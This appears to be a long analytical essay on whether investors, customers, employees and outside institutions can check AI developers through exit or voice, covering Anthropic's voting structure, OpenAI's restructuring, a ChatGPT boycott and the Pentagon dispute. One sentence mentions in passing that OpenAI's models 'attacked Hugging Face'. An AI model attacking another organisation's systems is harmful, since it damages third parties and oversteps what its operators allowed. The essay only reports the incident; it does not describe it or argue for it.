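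| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% |

If *k* is above 1, a small campaign doesn't change any firm at all.

These figures assume that people are willing to divest. An investor who divests gives up the higher returns on dirty firms and bears that loss alone. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody will divest unless some investors value the harm at three quarters of the clean-up cost or more. If every firm faced the AI developer's choice, with a cost of $100 million and a harm of $500 million, those investors would need a *λ* of at least 0.15. A *λ* of about one four-millionth would be enough for them to vote for safety.

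Customers who boycott a firm face almost the same problem. When some people stop buying, the price falls and others buy more. The formula is the same, except that *k* depends on how readily other customers buy more. The economists expect a boycott by skilled workers to be more effective than one by customers, because a firm can't easily attract additional skilled workers. This fits the evidence that AI developers worry about losing their researchers.

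Exit has an advantage over voting when most investors are purely selfish. The selfish majority would vote down any clean-up, but a committed minority could still push some firms to change by divesting. Its members would have to care a lot, and in the example the formula implies they would need a *λ* above 0.2.

Exit can also make society worse off. Suppose cleaning up costs each firm $100 million but prevents only $90 million of harm. Shareholders would rightly vote against it. But investors who care about strangers almost as much as about themselves might still divest if they expected many others to, and some firms would then clean up at a net loss to society of $10 million each. By the model's formula, this can happen only if more than half of all investors divest, so it is less likely than a campaign that achieves nothing.

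In a summary of their paper *Exit vs. Voice*, the economists Broccardo, Hart and Zingales write that people in experiments usually show too little concern for others to cause any divestment in the model, unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

### The evidence, and what the model leaves out

Studies of real campaigns mostly support the model's conclusion about selling. According to research that Broccardo and colleagues cite, the campaign to divest from South Africa under apartheid had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. Boycotts have a better record. One study found that 24 of 90 American boycotts at least partly achieved their aims. Another found that sales of French wine in the United States fell by 26% after France opposed the Iraq war, though other economists dispute this finding.

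Only 3% of shareholder proposals on social and environmental questions won a majority in 2016, compared with 20% in the first half of 2021. A majority vote isn't enough to change a company, but one study found that firms cut their toxic emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals.

The model leaves out publicity, which is probably the main strength of exit. Newspapers report a shareholder vote at most twice, when it is announced and when the votes are counted, but they can report a boycott every time another famous person joins. Successful boycotts mostly work by damaging a company's reputation, not its sales. Broccardo and colleagues accept that exit is better than voice at changing people's minds, but add that a campaign can do this well whether or not its cause is good.

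Savers can also combine exit and voice by switching investment funds. If someone moves her pension from a fund that ignores safety to one that votes for it, the second fund gains votes and the first loses them. If she instead sells shares she holds directly in the developer, she only passes her vote to the buyer.

### When the threat of a sale disciplines managers

The economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer made a better case for selling in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (2009). In their model, one large shareholder knows more about the company than other investors do. If she sells, they suspect that she has seen something bad, and the share price falls. A manager whose pay depends on that price wants to avoid this, so he may behave better even if she never sells or complains.

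Suppose a fund owns 5% of an AI developer and learns that the chief executive wants to skip some safety tests to earn a $1 million bonus for an early release. He owns $20 million of shares. If the fund sold its stake and the price fell by 10%, he would lose $2 million, so he does the tests.

A fund's threat to sell its shares can put pressure on a company even though someone else would buy them, because the sale gives the market new information. But the threat protects outsiders only if skipping safety tests is bad for shareholders, perhaps because an accident would ruin the company. Broccardo and colleagues point out that Admati and Pfleiderer assume investors are purely selfish. If the tests cost shareholders more than they save them, the same fund could threaten to sell because the chief executive is too careful.

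Some dangers from AI would hurt shareholders badly. Anthropic warned in the documents for its stock market listing that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Investors therefore have a selfish reason to want some safety, but they can lose only what they invested, so any harm beyond the company's value falls on other people.

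### Who can vote at Anthropic?

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anyone can now buy its shares on Nasdaq, but the company has several classes of stock with very different rights.

| Holder | Class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| The public and other ordinary shareholders | A | One vote a share, together 49.9% on most matters |
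| A company whose members are the seven co-founders | F, a single share | 50.1% on most matters |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T, a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Alphabet | N | None, unless the law requires it |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes on a narrow set of issues |

The founders also have ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, according to a second Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO*. This brings their combined share to about 61%. If they all agree, they could defeat a proposal for a stricter or looser safety policy even if every other shareholder supported it.

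In the model, concentrated control is a problem because large owners bear more of the cost. Each founder owns about 1.3% of Anthropic. If the company adopted the $100 million policy from the example, each would lose about $1.3 million and would need a *λ* of roughly 1/300 to vote for it, while a small shareholder would need only 1/4,000,000. Still, 1/300 is small, and the founders may care far more about outsiders than that.

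The trustees fit the theory much better. They have no financial stake, so a safer policy costs them nothing, and in the model they would support it if they cared about outsiders at all. But Anthropic doesn't have the binding vote that Broccardo and colleagues imagined, since the trustees can't veto a change to the safety policy and shareholders don't vote on it.

Amazon and Alphabet have the opposite combination of rights. They own about 11% and 10% of the company and have almost no votes, but a large sale by either would alarm other investors. They closely resemble the well-informed shareholder in Admati and Pfleiderer's model. But both also sell computing power, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so either might sell its shares for commercial reasons, and other investors couldn't necessarily infer anything about safety from the sale.

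Investors accepted these limits knowingly. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Broccardo and colleagues had predicted that founders might design a company this way if they expected shareholders to push for costly social policies.

The structure also benefits outsiders. When shares are widely held, a selfish buyer can offer slightly more than the market price, take over a careful company and drop its expensive policies. Each small shareholder accepts, because refusing wouldn't stop the deal. At Anthropic nobody can do this without the founders, at least while they keep control. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears.

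### The conditions on OpenAI's money

OpenAI's investors once faced tighter limits. In addition to the non-profit's control of the company, a cap limited how much profit they could make. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit's mission, which was meant to give OpenAI less reason to put profit first.

Investors used the threat of exit to push OpenAI to restructure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025, it agreed to a round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. A director who wanted to keep the old structure would have had to explain how OpenAI could manage without half of that money.

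OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to take control away from the non-profit. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. When it completed the restructuring in October, investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. The non-profit got a stake of about 26% and kept the right to appoint and remove directors.

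The investors therefore removed the limit on their profits but not the non-profit's control. It isn't clear how many of them had wanted to end that control, so we can't say that the attorneys general defeated them. The officials had an advantage because investors couldn't sway them by threatening to invest elsewhere. The case shows that investors can use their freedom to leave against a rule meant to protect other people, and that they are well placed to do so when a company needs a lot of money quickly. It doesn't show that removing the profit limit made OpenAI less safe.

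### OpenAI's investors in late 2026

OpenAI is still private. It filed for a listing in June 2026 and originally hoped to complete it that year. By the end of June it was considering waiting until 2027 to get a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). In the autumn its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of that year, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported.

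Some investors did hold back that autumn. In September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to about $20 billion in October after some investors reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). By December it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and still hadn't completed the round.

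Investors resisted OpenAI's attempt to raise $20 billion a few months after its models attacked Hugging Face, but their reported reasons were financial rather than about safety. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*, puts OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Investors doubted that the two companies should have such similar valuations. OpenAI responded with figures for its growing revenue.

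Investors who leave over losses push the company to earn more or spend less, whatever they think about safety. If OpenAI earns more by releasing products sooner, it could become less careful. If it spends less by buying fewer chips, its next models may take longer to train, which is what many safety campaigners want.

### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Trump administration said it would cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, although OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many users didn't trust that assurance and called on others to cancel ChatGPT. A campaign called QuitGPT had already started a few weeks earlier, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given money to a political group that supports President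 Trump.

Users reacted quickly. Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, estimated that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the day before. New downloads fell by 13%, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by about half, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

These figures don't measure how much money OpenAI lost. Few people delete the app on an ordinary day, so four times as many may still be a small share of its users, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription. QuitGPT claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only shared its messages or signed up on its website. Even if all of them had been paying $20 a month and never returned, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, about 1% of the $35 billion that Exame says OpenAI expected to earn in 2026.

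Any losses were temporary. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users at the time of the agreement and 1.2 billion by December. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but there is no sign that the boycott put the company in trouble.

OpenAI changed the contract. On 2 March, Sam Altman said the company had rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He published new wording that barred the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the systems without a further change to the contract.

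That was a real concession, made within three days, but customers may not deserve all the credit. Employees at OpenAI and Google were also protesting, and legal experts had criticised the original wording. The boycott's publicity probably mattered more than the lost subscriptions, as Broccardo and colleagues would expect. The boycott also didn't achieve its larger aim, since OpenAI kept its contract with the Pentagon.

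### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon became an Anthropic customer in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human control.

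By Anthropic's own account, pressure from one customer had already led it to drop most of its limits on military use before the public argument began. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. He argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

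An ordinary customer would have ended the contract at this point. Anthropic could have afforded to lose the $200 million, which would have been about 4% of its 2025 revenue even if paid in a single year. Its revenue rose to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

In early March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred its contractors from using them in their work for the department. Unlike a subscriber who leaves ChatGPT, the Pentagon could make other businesses leave Anthropic too, at least for their defence work.

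Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict:

- A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly enforcing the terms of a contract was neither. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she also concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it.
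- An appeals court in Washington ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The second law also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. The majority decided that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The dissenting judge said that the law doesn't cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions.

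The exclusion therefore remains in force under the second law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a new hearing (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

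Anthropic kept its two limits despite the threat of exit, but the Pentagon got what it wanted from other companies. OpenAI agreed to supply it on the same day the government broke with Anthropic, and Google signed its own agreement later. If all three had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force the companies to give in.

### Limits on use and limits on development

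Both disputes were about usage limits, which restrict what customers may do with a model, whereas a safety framework mostly restricts the developer. A company could let the army use its models for anything and still pause when they became too dangerous, or it could refuse all military work and never test for catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause took effect on 24 February, but three days later the company lost the Pentagon's business because it wouldn't give up its last two usage limits. The people who switched to Claude that weekend were rewarding a company that had just loosened its main safety commitment. Some may not have heard about the change, and others may have cared more about surveillance.

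Customers can judge a usage limit more easily than a safety framework. The Pentagon, for example, knew exactly which tasks Claude would refuse. A subscriber can't tell whether a developer tested its newest model properly, and a promise to pause doesn't affect the answers she gets today.

Businesses have more reason to ask about the risks they would bear themselves. A bank doesn't want a model that leaks its clients' data or breaks into other computers, and it may demand proof that the developer has tested for these risks. The largest customers could insist on that proof. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company warned investors that some large customers might reduce their spending, according to Financial Express. But the bank gains little from a promise to delay the next model, and it loses something if a rival bank gets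 a better one from another developer.

The appeals court's reasoning could connect the two kinds of limit. Some safety frameworks require a developer to build restrictions into its models or add programs that block dangerous requests. If the government objected to one of these safeguards, it might argue that the developer was "manipulating" the product, whatever the developer's reasons. No court has applied the law this way, but a developer that wants government contracts now has to consider the possibility when it writes its safety framework.

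## Does the freedom to leave a firm make constitutional limits on it unnecessary?

Freedom to leave can do much of what a constitution does for a firm's own members, especially those with good jobs waiting elsewhere. It does far less for outsiders, the main people a safety commitment protects, because they never joined the firm and so can't leave it. Laws, courts and regulators may in principle make rules inside the firm unnecessary for outsiders, as some people argue, but current laws still let developers weaken many of their promises.

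### Is a firm like a state?

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that employees have a moral right to govern their workplace. He made the case in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), using what philosophers call a parallel-case argument. If democracy is justified in a state, he thought, it's also justified in a firm, because the two are alike in the ways that matter. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, lists the seven assumptions behind it:

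1. The association's decisions bind all its members.
2. The association deliberates before it adopts a rule.
3. Only people who are subject to binding decisions should make them.
4. Each person's good deserves equal consideration.
5. Each adult is the final judge of her own interests.
6. The adult members are about equally well qualified to decide which matters need a binding decision.
7. If several people have equally good claims to something scarce that can be divided, such as votes, each should get an equal share.

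If all seven conditions hold for an association, every member is entitled to an equal share of power in it. Dahl assumed that they hold for states and argued that they also hold for firms. A firm can't imprison its workers, but it can dismiss them, and he thought losing a livelihood was a severe enough penalty to make a firm's decisions binding.

Critics doubted that employees are qualified to run a business. Dahl replied that employees almost always know more about their firm than citizens know about public affairs, so anyone who rejects workplace democracy for this reason should also doubt democracy in the state. Voters don't need to be experts either, as long as they can decide which questions to hand over to experts and on what terms. González-Ricoy (2014), in *Firms, States, and Democracy*, likewise compares the view that only the people who supply a firm's capital should have a say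 in running it to the view that only property owners should vote in a general election, which few people now hold.

Mayer points out that owning a machine lets someone stop other people from using it, but doesn't by itself give the owner a right to tell anyone what to do. The workers in a democratic firm could respect the owner's right by renting the machine, though owners may still feel that workplace democracy takes something from them.

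### The objection from exit

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that employers have no special authority over their employees. They compared an employer to a shopper who tells her grocer that she wants tuna and not bread. If the grocer lets her down, she can only shop elsewhere or, if he sold her bad food, sue him. Similarly, they thought, an employer who tells a typist which letter to type can only stop dealing with her or take her to court. If they are right, a firm has no governing authority for a constitution to limit.

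The comparison overlooks how much each side depends on the other. A grocer who loses one shopper still has hundreds more, but a typist has only one employer at a time and loses her whole wage if she loses her job. Adam Smith made a similar point about tradesmen, who didn't depend entirely on any one customer because they served a hundred or a thousand.

In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert Taylor (2017) accepts that employers can have too much power over workers, but he thinks competition is often the best protection. He starts from the republican tradition's idea of freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices whenever he likes and get away with it. A kind master still dominates his slave, because he could turn cruel at any time.

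Not all interference is domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a man who drinks too much, hands a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice. A friend who refuses to return it sooner is following the man's instructions. The example depends on voice, because the friend knows what to do only if the man tells him.

Taylor changes the example by imagining a market in key-keepers, who offer different services at different prices. The man could choose a keeper whose rules suited him and leave if she did the job badly. His choices would show what he wanted, and the fear of losing him would give her a reason to provide it, so voice would be "largely superfluous".

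Markets don't always work this well, and Taylor wants governments to make them more competitive and to help people leave bad relationships. He argued in an earlier article, *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor 2013), that competition restrains market power and can in the extreme case eliminate it. He called the policies this requires "Anglo-Nordic". Roughly, they combine the open markets of English-speaking countries with the help that Nordic countries give to people who change jobs.

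The philosopher Richard Arneson argued against Dahl that good alternatives and democratic rights can substitute for each other. In his view, someone who could work elsewhere but stays has accepted her lack of a vote, so her employer does her no injustice. Arneson allowed that workers in an isolated town with one employer might have a right to a say. By the same logic, if people could easily move between two neighbouring countries with a shared culture, citizens of the undemocratic one would have a weaker complaint.

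Mayer agrees with Arneson that employees have no right to workplace democracy, but thinks their freedom to leave can't be the reason. Leaving an American town is often easier than leaving a job. If easy exit removed the right to a say, most residents would have no right to vote in local elections, and a local dictator could tell anyone who objected to move.

Mayer suggests looking at how people become subject to an organisation's rules in the first place. A town imposes its rules on whoever lives there, without asking, and owes them an equal vote in return. A firm has to persuade people to join, and it may offer them a job without a vote. He compares this with a monastery, where monks don't usually elect their superiors. Leaving a monastery may be harder than leaving a firm or a town, but few people think the monks are entitled to a vote, because they chose to join an organisation they knew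 wasn't democratic.

### What Anderson says about the right to quit

In her 2015 Princeton lectures, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, which became the book *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued against the idea that quitting solves the problem. She defines private government as "government that has arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs" (quoted in the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘*), and she thinks most American employers govern this way.

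Elizabeth Anderson's argument rests partly on how few people can afford to quit. According to a review of her book *Private Government* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she estimates that a quarter of employees already know they work under a dictatorship, and that another 55% would find out after one oppressive decision by a manager. She excludes upper-level managers and people who are securely self-employed. Those who do quit mostly find another employer of the same kind. A review in American Affairs calls these employers "competing dictatorships".

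Her other argument applies even to people who can leave. She likened Alchian and Demsetz's view to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. The possibility of emigration may give a ruler a reason to restrain himself, but he still decides whether to do so and doesn't have to answer to anyone.

*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) defends the comparison between firms and states more generally. It describes the government of a typical investor-owned company as oligarchic, hierarchical and unequal. It rejects six objections to the comparison, including that workers can leave. Experience with states gives some support to its view of exit. Citizens of European Union countries can move fairly freely to other member states, yet nobody concludes that this makes elections in Belgium unnecessary.

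Anderson, of the University of Michigan, makes a fairly modest proposal of her own in *Private Government*. She suggests that the United States seriously consider codetermination, the German system in which workers' and owners' representatives manage firms jointly. The evidence on worker directors suggests that giving workers a minority of board seats would change little, so her argument may call for more power than the system usually gives them.

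### What follows when leaving is cheap?

Many AI researchers can leave more easily than the workers Anderson had in mind, although some would lose shares or a visa. The theories give them different claims to a say in their company:

| | What creates a claim to a say | Researcher with several job offers | Researcher whose visa depends on her job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Being subject to decisions backed by severe penalties | Weaker than most employees' claims, because dismissal costs her little | Strong |
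| Arneson | Having no good alternative | None | Possibly some |
| Mayer | Being subject to rules without having chosen to join | None | None, but she may be owed better alternatives |

When critics pointed out that employees can quit, Dahl answered that quitting was so hard that a job was hardly more voluntary than citizenship. That's a fair description of many jobs, but his argument is weakest for a researcher with several offers, because she can leave easily.

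Anderson's claim that few people can afford to quit doesn't apply to this researcher either, but her point about accountability does. Suppose a manager decides to skip a safety test. He has good reason to treat the researcher well, since a rival would hire her immediately, but he doesn't have to explain his decision and she can't appeal it. Resigning would free her from his authority, but he could still skip the test.

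Taylor could answer that this doesn't matter to the researcher once she has left. He is probably right about her pay, hours and treatment at work. If one company makes her work every weekend, another can win her over by not doing so. But she can't find a stricter safety commitment elsewhere if every developer has weakened theirs, and only a few people at a time can move to the best employer. Mayer quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen making a similar point about workers in general, that each may be free to escape, but only because the others don't also try.

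Mayer accepts that a choice to join a firm can mean little when the alternatives are poor. He would fix this by improving the alternatives, for example with a generous welfare state, and thinks an equal vote is too large a remedy. He compares it to guaranteeing every worker the same pay as the chief executive when a minimum wage would prevent exploitation. A government might also set a minimum level of voice that employees can't sign away, such as a union or protection against arbitrary dismissal. For AI researchers, the equivalent might be visas that let them change employers more easily and a ban on contracts that penalize criticism.

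Mayer's argument is a little harder to apply to a safety commitment, because the company can change the commitment after people have joined. A monk knows on his first day that the abbot is in charge. A researcher who joined Anthropic for its pledge to pause could have read that the company might revise its policy, so by Mayer's reasoning she has no right to vote on the revision. She would have a better complaint if a recruiter had told her the pledge was permanent, but that complaint would be about being misled, which better information would have prevented.

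### Protecting members and protecting everyone else

Most of this debate concerns what a firm owes its members. A state's members include most of the people it affects, because they live under its laws. An AI developer has a few thousand employees, but a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could harm millions of people who had never dealt with the company.

Exit protects these people less well, as a small change to the cupboard example shows. Suppose the cupboard holds fireworks, which mostly endanger the neighbours. In Taylor's market, the owner can pick a key-keeper who hands over the key whenever he asks. Competition makes key-keepers more responsive to him, which may leave the neighbours worse off. Similarly, competition between AI developers gives customers more of what they want, which may not include waiting for a safer model.

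Workplace democracy has the same limitation. Imagine that the 5,000 employees of a developer can vote on whether to keep a promise to delay a model:

- Delay would cost each employee $200,000 in lost share value, or $1 billion altogether. It would cost other shareholders $4 billion.
- Releasing the model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion. That is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. If we value each life at $10 million, it comes to $10 billion.
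- Each employee's own chance of dying is 1 in 8 million, which is worth $1.25 at the same rate.

The delay would do twice as much good as harm, but purely selfish employees would vote against it unanimously. Real employees care about other people, and many researchers care a great deal, so they might vote for the delay. But outsiders would then depend on the goodwill of people they can't remove, as with the small shareholders in the voting model.

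A democratic firm could try to give more people a say. *Migration and demos in the democratic firm* (2023) uses a case study of a worker-owned company to argue that workplace democracy raises new questions about who belongs to the firm's "demos", the group entitled to take part. An AI developer might give its contractors a vote. But it could give a vote to everyone who had ever worked on its models and still exclude almost everyone the models might harm.

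Dahl considered a wider idea in *After the Revolution?* (1970), that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. The principle is attractive, but each decision would need its own electorate, which for a release that might cause a global catastrophe would be everyone in the world.

Mayer was writing about employees and residents, but his test seems to give outsiders a stronger claim than employees. By his account, towns owe their residents a vote because they impose rules that residents mostly didn't agree to and can't refuse. Unlike an engineer who chose to join an AI developer, a shopkeeper in Nairobi never agreed to the risk that its model would help someone start a pandemic, and she can't refuse it.

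The comparison is inexact because a town gives its residents orders, while the developer only exposes the shopkeeper to danger. The law usually deals with danger through safety rules and compensation. People who live under a flight path don't vote for the airline's board, and most of them would be satisfied if a competent inspector checked the planes. Mayer's test is therefore a good reason to think that outsiders are owed some protection, but a weaker reason to give them votes inside the firm.

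### Why leaving doesn't end the matter

Someone who leaves an AI developer, such as a customer who cancels her subscription, still faces the risk of a catastrophe. Economists would call that risk a public bad because people are exposed to it whether or not they deal with the company, just as they get a public good such as clean air whether or not they pay for it.

Hirschman contrasted this kind of exit with an older American one. The United States grew because people left first Europe and then the crowded East. In his terms, they were leaving private goods. They weren't trying to improve the places they left, and soon "couldn't care less" what happened there. He called them immigrants rather than émigrés, who go abroad but keep fighting over their old country.

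A researcher who leaves an AI developer because of pay can forget about the company, like Hirschman's immigrants. One who leaves because she fears a catastrophe is more like an émigré, since the company could still harm her. She has given up her voice inside the company but still has a reason to speak from outside, which helps to explain why former employees so often write open letters, advise politicians or set up organisations to monitor their old employers.

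Exit can also make people too easily satisfied with their choices. Hirschman thought Americans were untroubled by industries with only two or three giant firms because they had faith in exit. As long as customers can switch firms, the market feels competitive to them. A few companies build the most advanced AI models, so switching between them may give customers the same impression while making little difference to the total risk.

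He also quoted the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who saw the western frontier as a way to escape the past. Turner noticed that when the free land ran out, Americans looked to political reforms such as primary elections and referendums, which he considered substitutes for that land. There has never been a frontier where people could escape a global risk, so Turner's reasoning suggests that outsiders need political protection from the beginning.

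Hirschman noted elsewhere that complaints from people who aren't customers can supplement competition. The managers of a paint factory may please their customers without knowing that the factory's smoke is making people in the next village ill. Sales won't fall, because the villagers don't buy the paint. The managers can learn of the harm only through complaints from the villagers or from others on their behalf.

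### Don't outsiders already have a voice?

Outsiders can sue an AI developer that harms them, complain to a regulator, or vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI. Societies control most of their dangerous industries in these ways. The neighbours of a chemical plant don't need seats on its board if inspectors can close it. On this view, a democratic country's constitution already covers AI developers, so the developers don't need constitutions of their own.

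Mayer argues on principle for leaving such matters to the public. He says police officers have no moral right to elect their chiefs, because law enforcement belongs to all citizens, and officers have a say only as citizens. Similarly, if a developer's choices endanger everyone, its employees and trustees have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much danger is acceptable. A legislature can also consider people who would lose from a pause, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help to discover. A board of unelected trustees might enforce a promise that most outsiders would want the company to drop.

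This is a strong objection to the idea that every firm must have a constitution as a matter of right. But it relies on public institutions to protect outsiders, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do so yet.

California's SB 53 still lets a developer weaken its own safety framework. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum that no company policy can lower, but any promise beyond it is voluntary.

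Under liability law, courts mostly act after the harm, and they can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1% of its value. Purely selfish owners would spend no more than $10 billion on preventing the disaster, even though it would be worth spending up to $100 billion. Victims might also struggle to prove that an AI model helped cause the harm, or which company's model it was.

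A shopkeeper in Nairobi can't vote in California. Her government could ban an AI model in Kenya, but that wouldn't protect her from a disease someone created with it in another country. Children and people not yet born have no vote anywhere. Only an international agreement could cover most of the people at risk, and even then some governments would represent their citizens badly.

An AI developer that dislikes a new law can itself threaten to leave by moving its research elsewhere, as owners of capital have long done over taxes. The threat is less believable when the company has billions of dollars of data centres in one place, but a government that wants the jobs and tax revenue may still give in.

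These problems don't show that internal rules would work better, because a company's own promises are even easier to change than a law. But internal rules and laws can support each other. Two attorneys general could influence OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. If its founders had set up an ordinary company in 2015, those officials would have had much less to defend.

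Legislators can also write limits into a firm's decision-making rules. Company law already does this for investors, for example by requiring a shareholder vote on many mergers, whatever the managers want. A legislature could similarly require a developer to get an independent body's approval before weakening a safety commitment, or to announce the change some months before it takes effect. Outsiders would then have constitutional voice inside the firm through a public decision rather than the company's generosity. One drawback is that a slow procedure would also delay the repair of a badly written commitment.

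### Rules need people to invoke them

Nobody can enforce a rule against skipping a safety test until somebody notices that a manager has skipped one. Courts and regulators often wait for a complaint, and trustees may see only what the managers show them. Outsiders can't see inside the company, so a rule that protects them may depend on an employee willing to report a breach.

Exit can therefore weaken constitutional voice as well as ordinary voice. Suppose ten employees learn that their company has broken such a rule. Two care strongly about the violation, and each has a 60% chance of reporting it. The other eight each have a 5% chance. They decide independently, and the company doesn't replace anyone who leaves.

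| Who has left | Chance that at least one person reports the breach |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 89% |
| Two of the eight who care less | 88% |
| The two who care most | 34% |

The company loses the same number of people in the last two cases, but only the departure of the two who care most does serious damage. The rule would still be in the company's documents, and an outsider reading them could not tell that it had become much less reliable.

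Even so, a rule of this kind requires fewer of the people who stay to act than persuasion does. In the example of the company with 1,000 staff, the managers would withdraw a weaker policy only if at least 500 people objected. Under such a rule, one person's report is enough, provided that whoever receives it has the power to act on it. The commitment could therefore survive many resignations that would otherwise have left too few people to defend it.

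It also matters whether former employees can invoke the rule. If only current staff can, every resignation removes someone who might have invoked it. If former staff can too, a researcher who resigned in March can still report what she saw in February, without fear of dismissal. But her knowledge will soon be out of date, and she won't hear about a test the company skips in June.

Staff can also use the threat of leaving to overturn a decision made properly under the firm's rules, as OpenAI's employees did after the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Governments rarely face this problem, because their citizens can't all emigrate within days. A rule is safer if a court or regulator enforces it, since employees can't remove a judge by resigning. But a judge can't order employees to stay, and if they all move to a developer in another country, the ruling may no longer cover the work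 it was meant to restrain.
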